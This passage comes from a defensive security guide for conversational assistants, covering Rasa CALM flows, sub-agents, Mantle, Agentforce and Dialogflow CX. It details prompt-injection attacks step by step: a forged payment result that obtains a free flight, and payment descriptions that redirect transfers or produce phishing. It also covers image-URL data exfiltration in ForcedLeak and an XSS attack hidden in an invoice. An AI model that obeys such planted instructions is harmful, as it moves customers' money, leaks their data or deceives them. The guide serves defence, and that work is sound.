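The check runs inside the ordering function, just before it places the order, so it applies whichever part of the system calls the function. A failed check stops the function with an error instead of returning "false", which a developer might forget to act on. Rivera's *Card-order confirmation and delivery checks in Rasa* keeps the check separate from the customer's confirmation. A thief will confirm an order to his own address, so confirmation can't show that the bank should allow the order.

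### A flight without a payment

Checking values in the backend matters just as much when they are supposed to come from another system. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), an article for the security company Akamai, works through an attack on Varda, a fictional prompt-driven travel agent. Varda's instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. The attacker wants to get a $602.24 flight without paying.

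He first asks Varda how bookings work and notes how it words its refusals, which reveals the payment rule. He then learns that the booking tool needs an identifier for the flight offer and a transaction ID from the payment tool. To find out what a successful payment looks like, he makes a real test booking and asks Varda to show him the payment tool's output. Finally, he searches for the flight he wants and asks for its offer identifier, which the chat window hides but Varda doesn't treat as secret. Offers expire, so he has to finish the attack soon after the search.

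The attacker pastes in a fabricated payment result with the right format and price, followed by a fake reply in which Varda acknowledges the payment. The model treats both as part of the conversation. When he asks for the booking, the model calls the booking tool with the invented transaction ID. The flight server accepts the ID because its developers assumed that the agent had already checked the payment.

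The booking call was permitted and its values were well formed, so a list of allowed tools would not have stopped it. Developer-written flows would help more. In CALM, a flow could take the payment before making the booking, and a fake result in the chat wouldn't make it skip a step. But the attack could work again if the developer let the model fill a `transaction_id` slot and had the flow skip payment whenever that slot was filled.

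Amit's main remedy is for the flight server to look up the transaction ID in the payment database. The server should also check that the payment came from this customer, covers the full price of this offer and hasn't already been used for another booking, because the attacker has a genuine ID from his test booking that would pass a check for existence alone. Amit also recommends a runtime filter, which Akamai sells. Varda is fictional, so the article doesn't show how common the flaw is, but the case for checking payments in the backend doesn't depend on that.

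### Commands nobody asked for

The model can also issue a command with no basis in what the customer wrote. The forum thread *LLM set's slots without user input* describes a product search in which the assistant asked whether the product should have an anti-slip coating. The user answered "no". The model set the anti-slip slot to false, but it also set the slot for a second coating to false before the assistant had asked about it. CALM normally skips a question whose slot is already filled, so the user would not have been asked about the second coating.

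The prompt already contained an instruction to use only information from the user. The developer reworded the slot descriptions without success. Adding a sentence to the prompt that called such behaviour wrong improved the results but didn't make them stable.

In another thread, *LLM mapping as fallback for slot mappings*, a developer using release 3.15.6 had the opposite problem. The model sometimes left a slot empty when the user answered a question with just "yes" or "no". The developer added an intent classifier to fill these slots, but in tests the assistant then sometimes stored the wrong value, especially for longer answers such as "yes i am sober". These are individual reports, and the first concerns GPT-4, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often current models make them.

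Some of Rasa's current prompts may encourage unrequested commands. The versions for recent Claude models tell the model that each message should result in at least one action, although a customer who writes "hmm, let me think" hasn't asked for any. In an example from another version, a user wants to set up a recurring payment, and the model is supposed to set the transfer type to "third party", which the user never mentioned. Guesses like this shorten conversations and are probably right most of the time, but the dialogue manager can't distinguish them from values the customer gave.

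The `ask_before_filling` setting helps when the premature value belongs to a later question, as it did with the second coating. For names and amounts, a developer could also check in code whether the value appears in the customer's own messages. Rasa's prompts include an instruction to copy text values exactly, so "John" should appear in them if she typed it. If she wrote "him" instead, the assistant would ask whom she meant.

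This check would add a question to some legitimate conversations, and it doesn't work for yes-or-no slots, where a button is safer. Flows the customer didn't request need a different safeguard. If a flow does something lasting, such as blocking a card, it should contain at least one step that the model can't complete on the customer's behalf. Otherwise a single mistaken StartFlow command could carry out the whole task.

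### Too many commands in one message

Lakera's testers got an assistant to respond to many requests in a single message. Rasa's prompts make this fairly easy, because most versions tell the model to start all the relevant flows at once if a message clearly matches several. This helps a customer who wants to pay a bill and check her balance, but it also lets an attacker do much more per message than the company expects.

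A message of 420 characters can hold about 20 requests of 20 characters each, and the default shortlist contains 20 flows. A company that allows ten messages a minute might therefore face 200 flow runs a minute instead of ten. If each run queries a paid credit-checking service, the company pays for every query. Security engineers call this kind of attack "denial of wallet".

A flow without questions, such as a balance lookup, is more useful to an attacker because it can run to the end in the same turn. A flow that needs an answer stops at its first empty slot and holds up the flows beneath it on the stack. Developers should therefore focus most on flows that cost money and need no answer.

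The most direct limit is on the number of flows one message can start. If the limit is three and a message asks for eight, the assistant can ask the customer which she wants first. SetSlot commands shouldn't count towards this limit, since an ordinary customer may give five details in one sentence.

Rate limits should count operations that cost money as well as messages. Twilio recommends limiting the calls that the model can make to a company's systems, and a developer could set such a limit for each customer. Botpress' *Preventing Abuse*, a page from another assistant platform, describes a monthly spending limit that caps the bill even if an attacker gets around the rate limits. But if a company-wide cap stops the assistant when the money runs out, an attacker can shut it down for everyone by using up the budget, so the limits for individual customers should take effect first.

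Even one repeated command can be expensive. In Rivera's *Survive a dropped confirmation*, a caller asks for a replacement card and the tool orders it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The model receives no sign that the order went through, so it orders the card again. To prevent this, the code computes a fingerprint from the card and the address. If the same request arrives twice, the code returns the first order's reference instead of sending a second card.

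An "already ordered" flag would be worse, because it would block a customer who had lost two different cards. The fingerprint includes the address so that a changed destination counts as a new request and has to pass the address check again. A bank can't use quite the same method for transfers, since a customer may want to send John $55 twice. Its payment code could instead accept each confirmation's one-time number only once.

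### Free text that other systems read

Some tasks require the customer's own words, such as a complaint, a delivery note or a message to the person receiving a payment. CALM's model stores the text in a slot, and the flow passes it to another system. An attacker can therefore write a malicious complaint that causes harm when something else reads it, even though the model stored it correctly.

If the next system is a database, it could run the text as part of a command. The parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection work here too, because the custom code behind a flow is ordinary software.

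If the text goes into an email, an attacker could use the company's address to send strangers a convincing message with a link to a fake login page. The developer can reduce this risk by sending emails only to the address on the customer's account and by removing links. If the message has to go to someone else, such as a note to a payee, the email should make clear that a customer wrote it.

The text may also reach another language model. Suppose a bank's staff use an assistant that summarises complaints and can access any customer's account. A complaint containing an injection then passes from the first assistant, which has few permissions, to one with many. The whitelist on the first assistant doesn't protect the second. A safer design would have a model without tools read the complaints and give the staff only its summaries.

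Each system should handle the slot's text safely at the point where it uses it, rather than rely on the text being cleaned once when it enters the slot. Rasa's documentation describes the latest message as "sanitized" before it enters the prompt, but a database, an email and a model each treat different characters or words as special. Removing every apostrophe might stop some crude attacks on a badly written database query, but it would also misspell the name O'Brien.

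Developers can sometimes avoid free text. Rivera's *What It Refuses* describes an assistant that helps financial advisers complete a record. If an adviser asks it to write a paragraph on why a portfolio suits a client, it can't store one, because the record has no free-text section and no tool accepts a paragraph. Instead, it offers the specific fields that cover the point. A bank could also use specific fields to record why a customer is closing an account, but a complaint form would be of little use without space for customers to describe the problem.

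### A payment description that changes a later transfer

A payment description is free text that one person writes and another person's assistant may display. This makes it a convenient way to plant an indirect injection:

1. An attacker sends the customer one cent. The description contains an instruction for her assistant to change her next transfer.
2. She asks to see her recent payments. A flow fetches them, and the assistant's reply includes the description.
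3. The reply becomes part of the conversation history.
4. She asks to send $55 to John. The model reads the history along with her request, and it outputs the right commands with one wrong value.
5. The dialogue manager accepts the commands, because they start an existing flow and fill its slots with values of the right type.

Rasa's prompts tell the model to use earlier messages only to aid understanding and to take information only from the user. These instructions should make step 4 less likely, but no code enforces them.

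The wrong value could be the attacker's own account, another of her saved payees, or an amount of $550. The $550 amount would benefit John himself, who may know that she is about to pay him. Different checks stop different versions of the attack.

| Check | Attacker's account | Wrong saved payee | $550 instead of $55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command list and slot types | No | No | No |
| Authorisation tied to her session | No | No | No |
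| Saved payees only | Yes | No | No |
| Range rule and funds check | No | No | Only if $550 exceeds a limit or her balance |
| Names and amounts must appear in her own messages | Yes | Yes, unless the names are alike | Yes |
| Confirmation button tied to payee and amount | If she notices | If she notices | If she notices |
| Descriptions kept out of the chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Authorisation tied to the session has no effect here, because the session is hers and she is allowed to pay any of these people. Keeping descriptions out of the chat stops all three versions, unless she pastes one in herself.

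### Injections close to the customer's own request

The attack depends on step 4, in which the model follows the planted instruction. *On Task, Off Track*, an October study by Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that models are much more likely to do this when the instruction asks for something close to the user's own request.

The researchers started with ordinary tasks from existing benchmarks and had a language model write injections that would make the result slightly wrong or harmful. In one banking task, the user asks an agent to set up a recurring payment for the amount she usually pays for Spotify, which is 50. The injection is in the subject line of another transfer. The benchmark's original attack tells the agent to change the user's password, while the new attacks tell it to schedule the payment one day late or to make it 51 instead of 50.

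Gong and colleagues tested seven models and allowed three attempts in each case. They wrote the injections in advance and didn't adapt them to any model. An attempt counted only if the agent didn't make the same mistake without the injection. The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover banking, travel and office work.

| Model | Original attacks | Slightly wrong result | Harmful result close to the task |
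|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

On a second agent benchmark, with tasks such as shopping, attacks that aimed for a slightly wrong result succeeded in 16.5% to 43.4% of cases. The researchers also tested models on the simpler tasks of answering questions about a document and summarising it. On these tasks, Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, followed the original attacks in 3.2% of cases and those that aimed for a slightly wrong result in 36.7%. Its training seems to have taught it to reject obvious changes of subject much better than small changes to the answer.

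The agents had no extra defences, and the models used little or no reasoning, so a well-protected assistant might do better. The comparison between columns is also imprecise, because most of the new attacks counted as successful once the agent made the wrong tool call, whereas the original attacks had to change the simulated environment.

A more important limit is that many of these wrong results, such as a payment that leaves a day late, would be useless to an attacker. Gong and colleagues had their language model write goals close to the correct result, whether or not anyone would profit from them. They didn't test whether this approach helps a thief with a fixed goal, such as moving money to a particular account.

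The study doesn't include a command whitelist, but its results imply that one would tend to block attacks that models already resist fairly well and leave many of those they resist badly. If an assistant has no way to change passwords, the original banking attack is impossible. The new attacks remain possible, because a transfer of 51 uses the same commands as a transfer of 50.

A whitelist is still worth having, since the attacks it blocks are often the most damaging. Even a 2% success rate would be far too high for password changes if an attacker could keep trying. But a bank can't use a model's low failure rate on a standard injection benchmark to estimate the risk that remains in its own assistant. Small changes to permitted commands are also harder for customers to catch. Someone who would be alarmed by a message about a new password could easily confirm a payment of $51 instead of $50.

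A company can measure this risk by testing its own flows. Rasa's dialogue tests already record the commands that each message should produce. A tester could plant an injection in a payment description that asks for a different value in one slot, then count how often the model outputs that value. Separate counts for the payee, the amount and the date would show which slots the company most needs to stop the model from filling.

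## Replies, retrieved text and promises

A planted payment description can harm a customer even if every command is correct. When a language model writes the assistant's reply, the description might make it output a false message, for example that her account is locked and she has to log in again through a link. The command whitelist doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what the model can change in the dialogue state.

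CALM can produce replies in three ways. The simplest is to fill a prewritten template with stored values, such as an amount. Developers can also have the rephraser reword the template to suit the conversation. For general questions, such as what a replacement card costs, a model can write an answer from documents that the software retrieves.

| Kind of reply | Who writes the words | Whose text can influence them |
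|---|---|---|
| Template | The developer | Anyone whose text the code inserts into it |
| Reworded template | A model, starting from the template | The customer, and anyone whose text has appeared in the conversation |
| Answer from documents | A model | The same people, and anyone who can edit the documents |

A template can still display a stranger's words. For example, a flow that lists recent payments shows each reference line exactly as the sender wrote it. The customer then sees an odd message beside a payment from someone she doesn't know, whereas a model can turn the same text into what looks like a polite notice from her bank.

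### How the rephraser works

Bocklisch and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to add their partner to a credit card. The assistant can't do this, and the template is just a statement that it can't help. The rephraser turns the template into an apology that mentions adding users to the card, so it is clear that the assistant understood the request.

Rasa's *Contextual Response Rephraser* describes the process:

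1. A flow or built-in routine selects a template.
2. A language model summarises the conversation so far.
3. The software puts the summary, the customer's latest message and the template into a prompt, and a model (GPT-5.1 by default) rewords the template.
4. The assistant sends the new wording to the customer.

Rasa doesn't describe any check that a rephrased reply keeps its original meaning. The rephraser can't change flows or stored values, but it needs the conversation as input, so the model receives any instructions in the conversation along with the developer's. Rasa warns that a malicious user could make the assistant say something unintended, and Lakera's testers later did so.

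A stranger's text can take the same route, because a displayed payment reference is part of the conversation that the model summarises in step 2. The model may leave an injection out of the summary, repeat it or follow it.

Rasa's list of known problems includes an accidental version of this. After the assistant uses the company's documents to answer a question, the rephraser sometimes replaces the developer's template message offering further help with a reworded copy of that answer, which it picks up from the conversation history. Rasa suggests switching off either the conversation summary or the rewording of that message.

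Without the summary, the prompt contains a transcript of the last five turns, which developers can shorten further. The rephraser then no longer receives a payment reference from ten turns ago, but it still receives one from the previous turn, along with the customer's latest message. A developer can also leave the whole conversation out of the prompt. The model can then vary the wording but can't mention the partner or the credit card, so the company might as well write several versions of the template by hand.

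The safest option is not to reword important messages. By default, the rephraser rewords only the templates marked for it and the standard messages in CALM's built-in routines. One setting extends it to every reply, which is dangerous for confirmation questions. Suppose an injection has put Alex in the recipient slot, and the template correctly asks whether to send $55 to Alex. If the rephraser writes "John" instead, the customer clicks "Yes" and the bank pays Alex. The button's one-time number doesn't prevent this, because it matches the stored payment, not the sentence on her screen. Developers can exclude a template from rewording by setting `rephrase` to false.

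This is a sensible precaution even without an attacker. Rasa warns that the rephraser's model sometimes slightly changes a message's meaning, and that a lower temperature makes this less likely. The default temperature is 0.3.

### Answers written from company documents

When a customer asks a general question, the command generator outputs a command such as `provide info`. According to Rasa's *Generative Search*, the software then searches the company's documents, using the last two turns of the conversation as its query by default. It gives the passages it finds, the conversation and the slot values to a model, which writes the answer.

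An attacker who can edit one of the documents the assistant searches, such as a page of customer tips, could add an instruction to give his phone number to anyone who has lost a card. When a customer asks about a lost card, the search would find the page and the assistant would tell her to call the attacker. The model would have issued one harmless command and changed no slots, and the search routine leaves the dialogue stack when it finishes. A test that checks only commands and stored values would therefore pass.

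The attacker doesn't need an injection for this, since a false phone number in the document might be enough. But an injection can also expose the customer's slot values, which are in the same prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two ways to get such data out of a chatbot. The model can write a link with the data hidden in its web address, which sends the data to the attacker when the customer clicks. It can also insert an image with such an address, and if the chat window loads images automatically, the data leaks without a click.

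Rasa's warning about prompt injection in this component mentions only user messages, although retrieved documents enter the same prompt. Developers can switch on a check that the answer is relevant to the question, but the thief's phone number is a relevant answer to a question about lost cards. They can also have the assistant list its sources, which should help the company find the poisoned page afterwards. However, a customer has little reason to distrust a page from her own bank.

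The risk depends mostly on who can edit the documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a company can presumably identify the employee responsible for an injection in internal material. For collections too large to check by hand, they suggest an injection detector. Neither safeguard helps much with customer records, where strangers routinely write some of the fields.

### A two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

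Payment descriptions are one of those fields. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their company, Blue41, ran on the assistant of the Dutch digital bank bunq. The testers sent €0.02 to a target account, with an injection in the payment description. When the account holder asked the assistant about recent transactions, the model read the description along with the other records and produced a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

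Such a message is more convincing than a phishing email because it appears in the bank's own app and can mention real payments. bunq's assistant already had filters, but Vissers and Van hamme say the injection resembled ordinary transaction data and contained none of the usual attack phrases. They report that bunq's changes fixed the flaw but do not specify what those changes were.

The account comes from Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents, and bunq doesn't appear to have published its own. Blue41 also published the case study without the bank's name, as *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant*. It doesn't report how many attempts the testers needed, and it describes a controlled demonstration, not a theft. The basic claim is still credible, since the attack needs only a model that reads strangers' text and writes the reply.

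The assistant was presumably Finn. *How bunq’s Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant* (Wilson, 2026) describes Finn as a system of several agents running on Claude models, so the case doesn't test a command whitelist. But the attack changed only what the assistant said, so a whitelist wouldn't have stopped it if a model wrote the reply.

Besides misleading a user, a reply can run code in the user's session. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company found in the assistant of its own, unnamed bank. The bank's website displayed the model's replies as HTML, the code that makes up web pages, so a reply could contain a program that ran in the customer's logged-in session. In one demonstration, the testers hid such a program in an invoice. When a customer uploaded the invoice, the program fetched her email address from the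 bank's systems and sent it to an outside server. The testers also got the attack to work through payment references, although there they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own message.

This attack bypasses a command whitelist because the program acts through the customer's browser and never reaches the dialogue manager. According to Positive Security, only the bank's extra login step for sensitive actions could still have prevented an attacker from emptying the account. The bank fixed the flaw within two days by encoding the assistant's replies, so that a browser displays any code in them as plain text. CALM developers should do the same for templates, since a stored value such as a payee's name could also contain code.

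### An embarrassing sentence, a transaction and a promise

In December 2023, a user got an American car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet for one dollar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite the case when discussing the risk of embarrassing screenshots. The chatbot had only written a sentence, and the damage was to the dealer's reputation.

In CALM, only a flow can move money or goods, so a reply that offers a car for a dollar doesn't change the price in the order if code takes that price from the company's records. A reply can still cause trouble if a customer acts on it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the law of chatbots, cites an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a chat assistant that made up an 80% discount. The customer then placed an order for more than £8,000. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but any shop in this position would have to choose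 between rejecting an order and honouring a price nobody approved.

Sometimes a company has to honour what its chatbot tells a customer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned wrong information, not prompt injection. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within days. The airline refused because its actual policy excluded applications after travel.

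Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and that the correct rule was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its site, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

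The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Someone who manipulates a chatbot into offering a one-dollar car would struggle to prove reasonable reliance. An honest customer who receives false information because of a stranger's injection would have a much better case, which would probably depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care.

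A German court has gone further, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In May, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on a medical practice's chatbot that had falsely described two doctors as specialists. The court banned the statements and held that the operator would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. If the ruling stands, a company can't defend itself by showing that its documents were accurate. The ruling wasn't final as of June because the court had allowed an appeal.

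A company's records can also protect it. A bunq customer moved her money into a savings account on a chatbot's advice, and for more than two months she couldn't use all of it because the account limited withdrawals. In March, the Dutch financial complaints body Kifid (2026) rejected her claim for damages because the chat log showed that the chatbot had told her straight away how many withdrawals she had left that month. An assistant that rewords its replies should therefore store the exact wording it sent, not just the name of the template.

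Companies may also honour a mistake without a ruling. The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay $5,000 extra for used X3* reports that a Canadian dealer's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a car. After a misunderstanding with an employee, the chatbot had mistaken the amount the customer owed for the dealer's offer. The dealer stood by the offer after CBC News contacted it. A rule requiring a plausible price would not have caught the error, since both amounts were plausible.

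### Giving the model less to read

One way to protect replies is context minimisation, which means removing text from the model's prompt once the model no longer needs it. For the car buyer who tries to get a large discount, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a model first turn her request into a database query. The software deletes her message before the model writes the reply from the query's results.

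Deleting a message may not remove an injection if the software keeps anything the model wrote while the message was in its context. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, obtains a diagnosis from a doctor or a database, and explains it to the patient. Deleting the patient's message isn't enough, because the summary might contain the injection. Deleting the summary too solves this, but then the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said. A compromise is to limit the summary to fixed fields with no free text, which works only if the symptoms fit those fields.

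One proposed chatbot for medicine leaflets finds the relevant passages and displays them unchanged, so every sentence comes from the approved leaflet. But users can't get a simpler explanation, and a manipulated search could still omit a warning about who shouldn't take the medicine.

Deleting the customer's message doesn't help against injections in retrieved text. For these injections, Blue41 recommends giving the model only the fields it needs for the task. A bank's assistant can calculate how much a customer spent last month without reading any payment descriptions. But without the descriptions, it can't find the payment she labelled "boiler repair" unless ordinary code searches them and displays the matches without showing them to a model.

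CALM developers can apply the same idea to document search, because Rasa lets them change the prompt and limit how much of the conversation it contains. Removing the slot values has little effect on answers to general questions and means that a poisoned document can't make the model leak them. Reducing the conversation to the latest message is more inconvenient, because a customer who asks about the fee for a replacement card and then writes "and from abroad?" would have to repeat the whole question.

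### Links, images and fixed wording

Code can also check a reply after the model writes it. The simplest rule is to remove all images and any link that doesn't lead to an address on the company's list. A stricter version has the model choose a link by name and lets code insert the address, just as the command whitelist lets the model name a flow but not write one. Customers lose some convenience, since the assistant can't link to a courier's tracking page until a developer adds it, or display a picture of a sofa unless code fetches it from the catalogue.

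These rules don't catch a reply that tells the customer to call a number or type in her login code. Blue41 recommends additional controls on requests for passwords, but code can't easily recognise every way of phrasing one. A bank could also display a permanent notice next to the chat saying that the assistant never asks for passwords or codes. Blue41 also suggests monitoring for unusual behaviour, such as replies that link to outside websites or leave out information the assistant normally displays. Blue41 sells this monitoring, which may detect an attack only after a customer has read the message.

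The company should decide the exact wording of replies about prices, refunds and deadlines. If the answer depends on the customer's order, a flow can fetch the figures and insert them into a template that the rephraser doesn't change. For general policies, Rasa's *Extractive Search* describes a setting in which the assistant finds the stored question closest to the customer's and returns its prewritten answer. No model writes the reply, so an injection in the chat can at worst bring up the wrong answer from the collection. Rasa still labels this feature experimental and recommends setting a minimum similarity so that the assistant doesn't answer from a poor match.

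Stored answers give the customer less flexibility. A grieving traveller gets the same paragraph as everyone else, and someone whose question involves two policies may find no stored answer that fits and have to wait for a human agent. The company also has to write every answer and keep it up to date, because fixed wording can be wrong too. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the sentence about the 90 days may have been a template. If the chatbot and the web page had both taken the rule from the same stored text, they could not have contradicted each other.

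## Sub-agents, other platforms and the software underneath

A flow works badly when nobody can list the steps in advance. A customer booking an appointment at her bank, for example, may turn down three proposed times, ask which branch has parking and then change the day. Since release 3.14, a CALM flow has been able to hand this kind of work to a sub-agent, a prompt-driven agent that handles one part of a task. The feature is still in beta. Many of the command whitelist's guarantees no longer hold while a sub-agent is running.

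### What a sub-agent may call and write

Only a flow can start a sub-agent. Rasa's *ReAct Sub Agents* describes the built-in kind, in which the model repeatedly chooses a tool and reads the result until the work is finished. Developers write the tools as Python functions or get them from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software.

For each server, the developer can list either the tools the sub-agent may use or those it may not. Both lists are optional, so a sub-agent without either presumably gets every tool on the server. Suppose a bank's server has tools for finding free appointments, booking one and changing a customer's phone number. Listing the first two as permitted is safer than forbidding the third, which would work today but wouldn't cover a tool added next month.

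The model may write different slots depending on how the sub-agent finishes. A general-purpose sub-agent finishes when the model calls `task_completed`, a tool with no parameters. A task-specific one runs until certain conditions are true, for example that the slot for the appointment time has a value. Rasa automatically gives the model a tool to set each slot in those conditions, and developers can't disable these tools. The software checks the conditions after each change and returns control to the flow once they are all true.

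An exit condition therefore also lets the sub-agent write to the slot it names. A developer might tell a sub-agent to continue until `identity_verified` is true, intending that the customer must pass the check first. This would also give the model a tool for recording that she had passed. Rasa's reference doesn't specify whether marking the slot as controlled would block the tool, so developers should keep any slot that grants access out of exit conditions.

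Developers can also write code that copies values from a tool's result into slots. This is better for values such as booking references, because the model doesn't have to retype them.

### What lapses while it runs

According to Rasa's *Overview*, a sub-agent by default receives the customer's latest message, the full conversation transcript and the current slot values, except internal ones. If the sub-agent needs an answer from the customer, the flow pauses. When the sub-agent finishes, the flow continues to the next step, and a fatal error cancels the flow. If the customer changes the subject, the software pauses the sub-agent and later offers to resume it.

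The command generator still interprets her messages in the meantime, and can use two extra commands. Rasa's prompts give the first, `continue agent`, the highest priority when she is answering the sub-agent's question. The second, `restart agent`, reopens a finished sub-agent so she can change an earlier answer. An injection could trigger a restart after the flow has checked the sub-agent's result, so the flow should repeat the check just before it uses the result.

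| | Ordinary flow steps | While a sub-agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | The developer | The model |
| What the model can write | Flow names and slot values | Tool inputs, exit slots and messages to the customer |
| When a tool's result can influence the model | From the customer's next message on | Immediately |
| Who writes the replies | The developer, unless a model rewords them | The model |

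The third row matters most for indirect injection, because an instruction in a calendar entry can redirect the sub-agent's very next tool call.

Some protection remains, because the sub-agent has only the tools the developer attached and can't rewrite the steps before or after it. If the flow requires a login first, an injection in the calendar can't remove that requirement. A team can still work out which states an attacker could reach, but it has to consider every sequence of tool calls with every possible input. This is manageable for two appointment tools but infeasible for a tool that runs any database query the model writes.

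The influence can outlast the sub-agent too, because its messages stay in the conversation history that the command generator reads.

A flow can also hand over to an agent that another team or company runs. Rasa's *External Sub Agents* explains that such an agent controls the conversation until its task is complete. The bank may not know which tools the agent has or what text it reads. The bank's own code converts the agent's results into slot values, and should validate them as strictly as anything a customer types. If the agent's online description directs traffic to a different host, Rasa's software won't send the bank's credentials there unless the developer has approved that host. This check can't detect whether an approved agent has followed an injection.

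### Mantle makes fixed order optional

In CALM, the developer fixes the steps and chooses where to hand over to a model. In Mantle, the model follows written instructions, and the developer adds controls where mistakes would have serious consequences. Rasa warns that without such controls the model can call a tool too early, skip a step or take the wrong branch.

One of these controls is an ordered block, a sequence of steps that code enforces. Rasa's *Ordered Blocks* advises that "Most skills don't need this", and that two to five steps are usually enough, because a customer who answers the fourth question during the first step breaks the fixed order. Since October, the AI helper in Rasa's Studio software has created Mantle projects, so a company that starts with Rasa today may well start with this looser design.

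Mantle still has a short list of built-in operations. Rasa's *Tools*, written before the October beta, describes eight, including operations that start a skill, store values and correct stored values. But the model can also call the developer's own tools and read their results. By default, it can call every tool in a skill's own folder while that skill is active. A developer can hide a tool until a condition holds, and the software checks the condition again before running the tool.

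One of Mantle's rules should limit the damage from a poisoned document. Once the model has searched the company's documents, the software withholds the skill's own tools for the rest of the turn. Rasa introduced the rule so that answering a question wouldn't restart the task, but the effect resembles Dongol's fence. However, the tools return on the next turn, so Dongol's guarantee doesn't apply.

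Mantle's approval step is weaker than it appears, because the model records the customer's yes or no. The model can still do this after a document search, so a poisoned page could make it record an approval the customer never gave. For anything expensive, a bank needs an approval that the model can't enter, such as one given in the bank's mobile app.

### Agentforce and Dialogflow CX

In the earlier version of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business assistants, the model made every decision. Salesforce acknowledges that the model could therefore handle identical requests differently. Since February 2026, developers have been able to combine instructions for the model with fixed logic that runs as code.

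Salesforce illustrates this with a bank transfer. The script collects both accounts and the amount, rejects amounts of zero or less and compares the amount with a limit. The model isn't offered the transfer action until a variable called `validation_passed` is true. Salesforce tells developers never to let the model set a variable that controls access to an action in this way. It gives this advice for reliability, because the model might fail to set the variable, but the advice is just as important for security.

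The gate controls whether the model can call the transfer, but not the amount it passes. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* explains that the model can fill in the inputs of actions it calls, and recommends using variables for these inputs sparingly, because too many can make the agent choose actions inconsistently. That advice is reasonable for a product search, but in a transfer it could let the model send $550 after the script has checked $55. The developer should tie the payee and amount to the variables the script has just checked. It is even better for the script to call the transfer itself, because the model can't fill in the inputs of actions that code runs.

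Agentforce has two other risks for payments. Developers can put checks in a block that runs after the model replies, but the software skips this block when it displays an action's output directly. A gate can also stay open after the action has run, so the model may call the action again. Salesforce describes this as a loop to avoid. With a transfer, it could mean paying twice, so code should close the gate as part of the transfer.

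According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, developers can also choose whether an action's output reaches the model. Withholding the output can bring part of an assistant close to the action-selector pattern.

Google's Dialogflow CX offers both developer-written flows and playbooks, which are written instructions for a model. By default, the model controls the conversation in a playbook, takes actions and writes the replies. Google Cloud's *Conditional actions* describes how developers can add rules that override the model, for instance when an order lookup has failed.

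The handover between playbooks and flows needs particular care because an injection can pass false values through it. Google Cloud's *Playbooks* explains that one common type of playbook generates values for its output parameters when it ends. The software copies these into session parameters with the same names, which flows can read. Suppose a payment flow checks a session parameter called `authenticated`, and a playbook has an output with that name. An injection in the playbook could then mark the customer as logged in, and the flow would act on that false value while still following its rules. The login result should come from the identity system, under a name that no playbook uses for its output.

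Playbooks also don't support telephone keypad input, so a bank that wants callers to confirm payments by pressing a key has to build that step in a flow anyway.

| Design | What the model may write directly | What code decides |
|---|---|---|
| CALM flow | Flow names and any slot open to the model | The steps, checks and calls to other systems |
| CALM sub-agent | Tool inputs, exit slots and messages | Which tools it has, and the steps around it |
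| Mantle skill | Fields marked for the model, and tool inputs | Which tools are visible, and the order inside ordered blocks |
| Agentforce | Values the developer leaves to it, and inputs of actions it calls | The scripted logic, and which actions are available |
| Dialogflow CX playbook | Tool inputs, output parameters and replies | Conditional actions, and any flow that takes over |

### ForcedLeak, an injection through a contact form

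In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an indirect injection against the earlier version of Agentforce. Companies can put a form on their website that sends enquiries from potential customers straight into Salesforce. Noma's researchers hid an injection in the form's description field, which an attacker could do without an account.

Nothing happened until an employee asked the assistant to deal with the enquiry. The model then read the description, looked up other potential customers' details and wrote a reply containing an image with those details hidden in its web address. The employee's browser loaded the image and, in doing so, sent the data to a server the researchers controlled.

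Salesforce's Agentforce assistant used only permitted actions. It was allowed to look up customer records for the employee, and the page was allowed to load images from a list of trusted websites. One address on that list had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce took the address back and, from 8 September 2025, stopped Agentforce from sending output to addresses outside a company's trusted list.

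That fix stops data from being sent to untrusted addresses but leaves the injection in the model's prompt. In the current version of Agentforce, a developer could also withhold the description field from the model, but the employee would then have to read the enquiry herself. The trusted list needs upkeep because someone else can later take over an address that was safe when it was added.

### A flaw in the shared environment

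All these controls depend on the software that runs them. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX that let an attacker take over assistants without manipulating a model.
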